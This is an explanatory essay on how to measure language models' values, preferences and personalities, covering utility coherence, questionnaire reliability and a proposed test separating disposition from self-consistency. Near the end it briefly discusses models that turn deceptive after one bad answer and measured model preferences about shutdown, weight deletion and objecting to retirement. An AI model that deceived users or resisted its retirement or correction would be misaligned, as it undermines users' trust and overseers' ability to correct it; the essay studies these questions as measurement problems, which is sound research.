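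Suppose a model prefers the kayak to $10 in one conversation, and $10 to the job as a fry cook in another. If its preferences are coherent, it should prefer the kayak to the job in a third. The model could work this out from its earlier answers if all three choices came up in a single conversation, but not when they come up in separate ones.

To measure coherence, Mazeika and colleagues gave each event a utility, meaning a number for how much the model values it. In their model the utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing event x over event y is

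P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ, from the normal distribution, turns a distance into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and 2 gives 98 percent. Suppose three events have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model then chooses the first over the second 84 percent of the time, and the second over the third equally often. The formula predicts that it will choose the first over the third 98 percent of the time, and a researcher can check this on a pair that played no part in the fitting. (With 500 events there are 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that the current estimates put close together.)

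The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose by coin flip, a quarter of sets of three options would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices. Three of their four sets of outcomes counted lives saved, so some choices were probably easy to predict for a model that prefers more lives to fewer. Accuracy was still 92.1 percent on the fourth set, which covered political policies.

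Pressure to agree with earlier answers can't explain any of this coherence. Mazeika and colleagues also asked their questions after long records of software work, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This suggests that a long context alone has little effect on them, but the software records contained no earlier answers about values for the models to agree with.

### How little a ranking requires

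Transitive choices are less impressive than they sound, because any rule that scores each event separately and picks the higher score will avoid cycles. A model that always chose the event with the longer description would have a utility function, and so would one that always chose the event that sounded nicer.

Other results in *Utility Engineering* rule out the most trivial rules. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers could also estimate an event's utility from a large model's internal state as it processed the description. A preference for long descriptions probably wouldn't produce the first result, but a general sense of which events are good for people could produce both.

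The larger the models, the more their utilities resembled one another, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. A ranking that nearly every large model shares is still a disposition, but we learn less from it about the character of any one model.

The researchers' treatment of near-ties is also open to question. On pairs where GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders turns this into 50 percent for each event, which the researchers count as indifference. They defend this by noting that utilities fit much better after averaging. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the habit, including a bias toward one letter strong enough to hide a real preference. Log-odds could help reveal such a preference, because a model that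 gives "A" a probability of 99.9 percent in one order and 98 percent in the other isn't indifferent.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The paper's most widely discussed result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked GPT-4o to make that trade. Mazeika and colleagues had it choose between saving various numbers of people from various countries, and then fitted a curve for each country, where N is the number of people saved:

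U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (b₂ − b₁) / a. If the curves differ in height by 0.5, the exchange rate is 2.7 to 1 when a is 0.5, but about 12 to 1 when a is 0.2. A slight preference for one country therefore produces a large exchange rate if the number of people has little effect on the model's preferences.

The preference for some countries over others may also depend on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test with the same countries and two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which made models favour one group or the other, the countries again fell into a hierarchy. On a five-point scale, whose midpoint let models value the lives equally, the scores were much more uniform. A preference that mostly disappears when the model can decline to choose looks more like a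 way of breaking ties than a deeply held value, though the midpoint could also be masking a real preference.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader who had rerun part of the experiment objected that the prompt asks which of two pieces of news describes a better world without explicitly saying that the people in the other option die. When the reader added this, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The paper's first author replied that the wording was deliberate and reported that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before choosing.

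These objections suggest that a model can give coherent answers across hundreds of separate conversations in one format, and a noticeably different set of coherent answers in another. None of the objections supports self-consistency as an explanation.

### Inconsistencies with a pattern

A utility model treats every choice that departs from its ranking as random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The test is stricter than checking for cycles. If a language model chooses x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 80 percent of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80 percent of the time.

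The choices of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b broke this rule. Whole groups of outcomes followed an order that the overall ranking could not explain, and the inconsistencies remained when the prompt and the order of the options were held fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' formula could accommodate a few violations, because an outcome with a very uncertain utility pulls all its comparisons toward 50 percent, but violations by whole groups are harder to explain that way. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. Perhaps the number of victims decides some comparisons and their age decides others, an inconsistency that would be familiar in people too.

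Asking a model for amounts is a harder test of coherence than asking it to choose. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a particular person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for a kettle and $50 for a toaster, then $20 should be the fair payment for swapping one for the other. The models' estimates departed from this arithmetic, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize them. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own. But they show that a model can give valuations that each look sensible without having a consistent set of values behind them.

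### One item at a time, in 1,250 versions

Personality questionnaires offer a similar test. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Gregory Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues, covers 18 models and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. To keep other items from influencing a rating, the researchers put one item in each prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible ratings.

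The researchers created the simulated respondents described earlier by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale, which makes 1,250 combinations. They used the same 1,250 for a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, a 44-item one, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

In the larger instruction-tuned models, the results were highly consistent. Scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90 in both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model. Agreeable respondents also scored lower on aggression, as agreeable people do. In the three Llama 2 base models, scores on the two questionnaires were practically unrelated, while in the chat versions their correlations were roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

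Alpha followed the same pattern. It was mostly above 0.9 in Flan-PaLM 62B, but ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 in the base model of the same size. The negative values could mean that some prompts made the base model lean toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, like the fixed leanings in the ten-item example.

The coherence survives separate conversations, but the conversations for each simulated respondent share a biography. One biography describes someone who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. If a model infers from this that the person is kind, it will rate kindness highly on both questionnaires without seeing its earlier answers. Like a high alpha from assigned personas, the high correlations mostly show how coherently the model plays a role.

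### Recognizing what an item measures

A model may also give matching answers in separate conversations because it can recognize what each item measures. For example, "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness. If a model has learned in training that an assistant should sound agreeable, it can rate this and every other agreeableness item highly. The answers would then match even though each was given in its own conversation and could not influence the others.

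A model can do this with only one item in the context, whereas Salecha and colleagues found that recognizing the test itself is easier with several. Meyer and colleagues measured a bias toward agreeing with items, which is also different, because a model that understands a reverse-keyed item can present itself as agreeable by rejecting it.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value. On four standard questionnaires, the average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83. They then rewrote 84 items to make them less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

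The study measured coherence as the share of variation in ratings explained by the trait or value each item belongs to. If a model gives every agreeableness item a 5 and every neuroticism item a 1, the trait explains all the variation. If both traits get the same mixture of 5s and 1s, it explains none. Across eight open-weight models, rewriting the personality items cut the share from 49 to 24 percent, with a drop in every model. For the values items, it fell only from 53 to 43 percent, which was not statistically significant.

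Recognition is a natural explanation for the fall in the personality results, but the rewritten items may also be worse measures of personality. For example, many talkative people stop talking when everyone else does, so an item about this could measure talkativeness poorly. If people's answers to the rewritten items are also less consistent with each other, the experiment would be evidence about the items, not the models.

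A comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which answered the same items, is harder to dismiss. Instruction tuning raised the share from 42 to 61 percent on the original values items but made practically no difference on the rewritten ones (45 percent for both versions). This suggests that instruction tuning mostly taught models to respond to recognizable value words. However, there were only four pairs of models, and Song and colleagues found no such consistent pattern in the personality questionnaire.

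### The probabilities of ordinary replies

If a model has a value such as benevolence, that value should show up in the advice it gives. To test this without a questionnaire, Song and colleagues used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and these ratings linked particular replies to values and traits. Song and colleagues measured the probability that each model would write each reply.

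| What the models answered or scored | Variation explained by value or trait | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 values items | 53% | 23% |
| The same items, rewritten | 43% | 23% |
| 44 personality items | 49% | 9% |
| The same items, rewritten | 24% | 9% |
| Ordinary replies linked to values | 4% | 4% |

Replies linked to the same value were roughly as scattered as random groups of replies, and the result for personality traits was similar. The overall profiles didn't match well either. Two values questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly (average rank correlation 0.74), but the correlation between questionnaire and reply probabilities was only about 0.3.

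Part of the gap probably comes from the measurement. The probability of a whole reply depends on its length and wording as well as on the values it expresses. If a model gives each token a log-probability of −1 on average, a 60-token reply has a total log-probability 20 lower than a 40-token one, regardless of what either recommends. Song and colleagues found that the profiles still disagreed after they adjusted for length, but differences in wording would remain. Human ratings of the same replies avoid this problem, yet even there the value explained only 8 percent of the variation, against 2 percent expected by chance. A method that detects so little structure in people could easily miss a modest amount in a model.

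The contrast in size remains despite this objection. A model's values are too faint to detect in these replies, though a reader who saw only the questionnaires would expect them to be obvious in nearly everything it writes.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

The probability of a reply is still an indirect measure of behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It compared their scores on questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. For example, the models decided how many cards to turn over in a gamble, stated their confidence in factual answers, and judged a moral dilemma before and after a user disagreed.

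About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent by chance. Among individual models, Qwen3-235B did best, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction. GPT-4o had 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, but neither was clearly better than chance.

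This is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it seems. When Han and colleagues analysed one model at a time, their respondents were 27 runs of that model, which differed by system prompt, temperature and chance, and they adjusted for prompt and temperature. As with alpha, a firm disposition would leave little variation to analyse. This is like testing whether taller people weigh more by measuring one person 27 times. Analyses that pool the models avoid this problem, but 12 models are a small sample for studying individual differences.

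Researchers can get around this difficulty by using personas to create large differences on purpose. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, using three methods from earlier research, and the models' agreeableness scores on questionnaires rose sharply every time. But the models became at most slightly more likely to give in to a user who disagreed with them about a moral dilemma. Telling them to have strong self-regulation also changed their questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on how much they gambled.

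The prediction about dilemmas may be wrong to assume that an agreeable character gives in, since a kind person can hold firm on a moral question. Serapio-García and colleagues found that personality prompts did change the social media posts a model wrote, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports effects on performance in other tasks. A persona seems to carry over to some behaviour, most easily to the model's writing style.

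Song and colleagues also tried personas, such as a young person or a right-wing voter, and compared the resulting changes with survey data on real groups. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 for the probabilities of ordinary replies.

| Persona | Questionnaire | Ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
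| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |

Song and colleagues describe the changes in the replies as incoherent, but the numbers in the last column come in pairs of similar size and opposite sign. This could be because the models responded mainly to being given a persona, and much less to which one it was. Real left-wing and right-wing voters differ from the average in roughly opposite directions, so if every persona shifted the replies in about the same way, that shift would match one group's difference and be the opposite of the other's.

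### Preferences as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it prefers. They first ranked each model's preferences in separate prompts, then had it write essays, summarize grant proposals, report on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then chose the better piece of work without seeing the promised outcome.

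The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to make sure that the quality of the work could change and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

A plain request for more effort improved performance in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models evidently could do better. The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of them. Preferences of the same kind predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

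The preferences may still be real. A translator may care which charity receives a donation and still translate every document equally well, and developers presumably want a model to do good work whoever benefits. The sponsor was also imaginary, and a model may well have treated it that way. But the result does mean that we cannot infer from a coherent ranking that a model will pursue what it ranks highly.

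The harmful causes did affect the models' work. They included only outcomes that training had probably taught all the models to avoid. Some models refused outright. After the researchers removed the refusals, the remaining entries were still worse than those written with no cause attached, especially the grant summaries, which won only 29.9 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences measured in separate conversations may therefore predict what a model recommends or refuses better than how hard it works.

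## A test design that separates disposition from self-consistency

An experiment with four conditions can separate the explanations, and researchers have already tried most of its parts individually. For example, a questionnaire might have 20 yes-or-no questions about honesty. The honest answer is No for ten of them, such as "May a manager hide coming layoffs?", and Yes for the other ten, such as "Should a manager announce layoffs even if morale will suffer?"

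The researcher first asks the model each of the 20 questions many times, each time in a fresh context. Next, the model answers all 20 in one conversation, over many runs with the questions in random order. The researcher then reverses some of the earlier answers in those transcripts and has the model answer the next question again. Finally, the researcher repeats this step with the same reversed answers attributed to another speaker.

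In the table below, "commitment effect" means the model follows its earlier answers because they are its own, and "ordinary influence of context" means it follows them as it would any relevant text.

| Condition | Disposition | Commitment effect | Ordinary influence of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | Answers favour honesty | No shared lean | No shared lean |
| One context, random orders | Every run favours honesty to a similar degree | Some runs favour honesty and others don't | Some runs favour honesty and others don't |
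| Some earlier answers reversed | Later answers stay the same | Later answers follow the reversal | Later answers follow the reversal |
| Reversed answers credited to another speaker | Later answers stay the same | Later answers follow much less | Later answers follow about as much |

These are the pure cases. A real model may well combine all three, and the experiment can measure how much of each there is.

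### How much the runs vary

For each run in a single context, the researcher calculates the share of honest answers, then measures how much that share varies between runs. Suppose the model gives the honest answer to each question half the time, and its answers are independent. One answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the average of 20 has a variance of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ instead, the variance is larger by the factor

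variance ratio = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of questions. In the urn example ρ was 1/3, which gives a ratio of 7.3 for 20 questions.

| Invented model | Average over all runs | Standard deviation of run averages | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% honest on each question, independent answers | 50% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 50% honest, correlation of 1/3 | 50% | 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 90% honest, independent answers | 90% | 0.07 | 1 |
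| 90% honest, correlation of 1/3 | 90% | 0.18 | 7.3 |

The first two models have the same average, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss the copying. The third model has a disposition but no self-consistency pressure. Its runs look coherent, with about 18 honest answers out of 20, yet the number of honest answers varies less from run to run than the number of heads in 20 coin flips. The last model has both a disposition and self-consistency pressure.

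Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of answers in a run by it gives the number of independent answers they are worth. With a design effect of 7.3, 20 answers are worth about 2.7 independent ones. Temkit used the same formula to account for the repeated use of 63 test items, and estimated that 8,387 scores were worth about 870 independent ones.

The variance ratio carries the same information as Cronbach's alpha (7.3 on 20 questions corresponds to an alpha of 0.91), but it is easier to interpret because independent answers always give 1. A ratio below 1 means the answers are negatively correlated on average, which negative coupling would produce. With 100 runs of independent answers, the measured ratio would typically differ from 1 by about 0.14, so even an average correlation of 0.02, which gives a ratio of 1.38, would usually be detectable.

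The researcher can estimate what independent answers would look like by shuffling each question's answers among the runs. This keeps the share of honest answers to each question but breaks any link between answers in the same run. Comparing the runs with answers from fresh contexts would be less reliable, because a model that recognizes the test may answer every question differently, whether or not it copies its earlier answers.

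A high ratio doesn't prove that the earlier answers are responsible, because each random order is also a different prompt. Opening with a question about a dying patient might make the model more lenient throughout the run, whatever it answers. Repeating each order several times helps, since runs with the same order can differ only because of what the model wrote. But if the model nearly always gives the same first answer in a given order and then copies it, those runs will hardly differ, even though the first answer is shaping the rest. The reversed answers can separate the effect of earlier answers from the effect of question order.

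### Reversing the answers and changing the speaker

Suppose the model's answers follow an urn process and eight of its first ten were honest. The probability that the next answer is honest is 9/12, or 75 percent. If the researcher changes six of the eight honest answers to dishonest ones, the probability drops to 3/12, or 25 percent, a change of 2.20 in log-odds. Changing just one would lower it only to 67 percent, a change of 0.41 that a small experiment could miss. A model with a 90 percent disposition to answer honestly, independent of its earlier answers, would stay at 90 percent in every case.

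The researcher should compare the altered transcript with the original at the same point in the run, not with a fresh context. Temkit found that even a balanced history changed the answers, so comparing it with a fresh context would mix the effect of what the earlier answers said with the effect of being partway through a test. The researcher should also check, as Armstrong did, that nothing else in the transcript has changed.

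The user's messages have to stay the same too. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a measure of this kind. Researchers plant "wrong" or "acceptable" as the model's first verdict, keep the user's next message the same, and compare the model's second verdicts. They do this separately for neutral messages and for messages in which the user challenges the verdict or states an opinion. A model may give in to a user because it defers more to users or because it holds on less to its earlier verdict, and the separate measurements show which. The researchers call their measure "commitment", but it is only the size of the planted verdict's effect, which ordinary influence of context could also produce.

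Crediting the model's earlier answers to another speaker can separate disposition from self-consistency, provided nothing else changes. The earlier authorship experiments often changed something else too, such as the speaker's stated accuracy or the position of the text. The best speaker is probably another copy of the same model, because it should be equally reliable and avoids the sycophancy that answers credited to the user could prompt.

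A further version helps to separate commitment from character inference. The user lists the answers in a message and tells the model that it gave them earlier. If this list influences the model more than the same list credited to another copy of the model, that favours character inference. If answers in the model's own turns have still more influence, the difference might be due to commitment or to the answers' position in the conversation.

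### Generalizability theory

The four conditions vary what comes before a question, but a profile can also depend on the choice of questions, their order, their wording, and chance differences between runs. Researchers can use generalizability theory, developed by Lee Cronbach and colleagues, to estimate how much variance each source of variation, called a facet, contributes alone and in combination with others. They can then use these estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be.

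For the 50/50 model with a correlation of 1/3, each answer's variance of 0.25 has two parts. One third of it, 0.083, belongs to the run, because it raises or lowers all the answers in that run together. The other 0.167 belongs to single answers. The variance of a run's average is therefore

0.083 + 0.167 / k

Adding questions to a single run reduces only the second part. Going from 20 questions to 200 lowers the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.29, while averaging ten separate runs of 20 questions, which also takes 200 answers, lowers it to 0.10. If each question is asked in a fresh context, the part that belongs to the run is zero, so every extra answer lowers the standard deviation.

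Averaging over items works well when the main problem is noise in single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the same model often gave different answers to identical prompts. But across 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the 50 models' average scores correlated at 0.915 between the two.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) is the most relevant application to language models. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. Each model was asked about each outcome in five question formats, five times per format. The formats included a choice between two outcomes, a test of how bad an outcome had to be before the model would give up points to avoid it, and a direct request for an exchange rate. Every prompt stood alone, so no answer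 could influence another.

Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6 percent of the variation in preferences between models changed with the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the figure averaged 27.8 percent.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that belongs to the model and would survive a new choice of formats and repeats. Hung's formula is

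G = M / (M + F/f + E/(f·r))

where M is the variance in models' preferences that holds across formats, F is the variance that changes with the format, E is the leftover noise, f is the number of formats and r is the number of repeats. Hung's estimates were 0.028 for M, 0.196 for F and 0.328 for E, so five formats with five repeats give a G of 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individuals, would take about 38 formats.

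These numbers cover only differences between models, so a preference that all five models shared would add nothing to M, although it would still be a disposition. Shared preferences accounted for 17.9 percent of the total variance in Hung's data, compared with 2.7 percent for M. Hung wrote the favourable version of one format for this study, and notes that a mistake in its direction could explain why its results correlated negatively with another format's. So the study is good evidence that fresh contexts don't make a measurement independent of its format, but weaker evidence that models have no stable preferences.

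When each outcome was taken alone, human oversight had a coefficient of 0.89, while weight deletion, memory and leaving a distressing conversation all had coefficients of zero.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that the text wrapped around each item matters in much the same way. The model accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the study's measurements. The coefficient would reach 0.541 with unlimited wrappers but only 0.021 with unlimited items.

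Estimates from a handful of models can be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for safety tests on five models, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. Shares of variance also depend on what else the researchers vary. *Stable Personas* (2026) attributes only about 7 percent of the variance to differences between conversations under identical conditions. But the models played characters of low, moderate or high intensity, whose average self-ratings ranged from 1.2 to 29.0. Differences that large would make almost any other source of variance look small.

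None of these analyses treats the model's earlier answers as a facet. To add them, a study would give every model the same items, both in fresh contexts and after several different sets of inserted answers. The variance due to the inserted answers could then be compared directly with the variance due to wording or format.

### Practical checks

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers agree almost perfectly at temperature 0. The researcher therefore has to sample at a higher temperature or read the probabilities directly.

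Some answers will hardly vary at any temperature. This happened with nearly every pair of questions in Kang's pilot. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs. Such items can't contribute to a variance ratio, so a test of self-consistency needs questions that the model answers differently across fresh contexts. But dropping the items with stable answers would discard the best evidence of a disposition. The questionnaire should include both kinds, and the researcher should analyse them separately.

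The labels need balancing as well. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' survey answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options, and moved closer to an even split after researchers adjusted for this. The researcher should therefore swap which letter stands for which answer, or which of Yes and No comes first in the instructions. More repeats won't reveal this kind of bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, compares a consistent error to a perfectly reliable thermometer that is still wrong because it always reads two degrees too high.

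Reverse-keyed items show what the model is copying. In the example, the researcher can calculate the variance ratio for both the share of honest answers and the share of Yes answers.

| What the urn counts | Ratio for honest answers | Ratio for Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stances on honesty | 7.3 | 0.67 |
| The words "Yes" and "No" | 0.67 | 7.3 |

The instructions shouldn't ask for consistency. A prompt in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) presents 40 descriptions of people's values together and tells the model to apply consistent criteria to all of them. This may be meant only to keep the scale steady, but it could also encourage the model to match its earlier answers.

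Paraphrases that hide a questionnaire's purpose can reduce the chance that a model recognizes the trait and answers accordingly, but they are hard to write. After Song and colleagues disguised their personality items, models still identified the trait fairly well, with the F1 score falling only from 0.85 to 0.68. The disguised questionnaires did agree somewhat better than the originals with the models' probabilities for ordinary replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that different versions of a prompt are interchangeable only if they all measure the same thing. A paraphrase that turns a question about honesty into one about tact would add variance unrelated to wording.

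Finally, the researcher needs to measure behaviour. In the layoffs example, they could count how often the model, in a fresh context, refuses to write the misleading memo or includes the truth. Such a measure is worth trying on people first. Song and colleagues checked that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which of the ordinary replies they identified with, so the mismatch the team found in models is harder to blame on the replies.

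### The objection from deployment

Sandhan and colleagues object to testing models in fresh contexts at all. They call it the "Disney World test" because it leaves out the conversation history that shapes a model's answers in real use. Their example is a tutor whose developer-assigned personality might drift as it talks with a student. One could go further and argue that if a deployed model always has a history, the coherence it builds up during a conversation is part of its character, whatever the cause of that coherence.

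This is partly right. A student whose AI tutor stays patient for an hour has no reason to care whether the patience came from training or from the tutor matching its own first reply. And good behavior in fresh contexts is not very reassuring if the model behaves badly after ten minutes of conversation.

But a model can be coherent within each conversation and still show very different characters in different conversations. If the tutor follows the 50/50 urn, one student in 21 gets honest answers to all 20 questions, and one in 21 gets no honest answers. Both would describe a tutor with a settled character, but the next student couldn't rely on either description. The model does have a lasting tendency to follow its earlier answers, but that isn't the same trait as honesty.

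Giving a model a whole questionnaire in one context may be no more realistic than asking each question in a fresh one, because few students ask a tutor 20 questions about honesty in a row. It would be better to take a varied sample of real conversations, copy each one several times, and add a single test question to each copy. Each answer would then depend on a realistic history but not on the other answers.

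*Stick to your Role!* (2024) is an early template. Models played fictional characters or real people, held short simulated conversations on various topics, and then answered a values questionnaire. The researchers checked whether the characters kept the same ranking on each value across topics. All the models were less stable than people, even though the comparison favoured the models. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the results are out of date, but the method would work on current models.

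Newer studies suggest that ordinary conversation histories and situations do affect a model's scores. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, four of five models had higher symptom scores after nine exchanges of neutral dialogue. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that personality scores were stable under neutral conditions but shifted when researchers described a location or an event. The shifts were limited in the models themselves but much larger in some agent systems built on them, especially AutoGen, whose conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points for several of the described locations.

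*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes from results like these that a model's traits are distributions instead of fixed quantities. That is a reasonable way to accommodate the objection, and a researcher can then report both the average and the spread over realistic histories. The objection doesn't justify treating one coherent run as a description of the model.

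### Which measure suits which use

| Use | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Checking what values training instilled | Fresh contexts, with varied wordings and formats |
| Predicting how a tutor or assistant will behave | Single questions and tasks after realistic conversations |
| Checking whether one bad answer leads to others | Reversed answers, followed by a measure of behaviour |
| Simulating people who take a survey | One context, in the order people saw, compared with human order effects |
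| Judging many separate items | A fresh context for each item, as Temkit advises |
| Studying a model's preferences for its own sake | Fresh contexts and many formats, plus choices with a cost |

An average is often the wrong summary for safety. If a model is honest in 99 percent of conversations but becomes consistently deceptive after one unlucky answer, its average is excellent, but the deceptive one percent may do serious damage. A tester should therefore look for the conversation histories that change the answers most and estimate how common they are.

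Simulating human surveys is the one case where removing the influence of earlier answers could make the result worse. People's answers to the Gore question depended on whether they had just rated Clinton, and a simulation that asks each question separately can't reproduce that. A simulation that keeps earlier answers still has to match the size and direction of the human effect, which a model may exaggerate.

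The choice of measure matters in practice for model welfare because, as Hung recounts, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to interview its models before retiring them and to publish their answers. An interview lets a model explain itself more than isolated questions do, but the model's later answers may follow from its first. An interviewer could repeat the interview with the questions in different orders, and ask the most important ones, such as whether the model objects to its retirement, in fresh contexts and several formats. If the model objects only in interviews that open with a question about loss, the published transcript should come with those of the other interviews.
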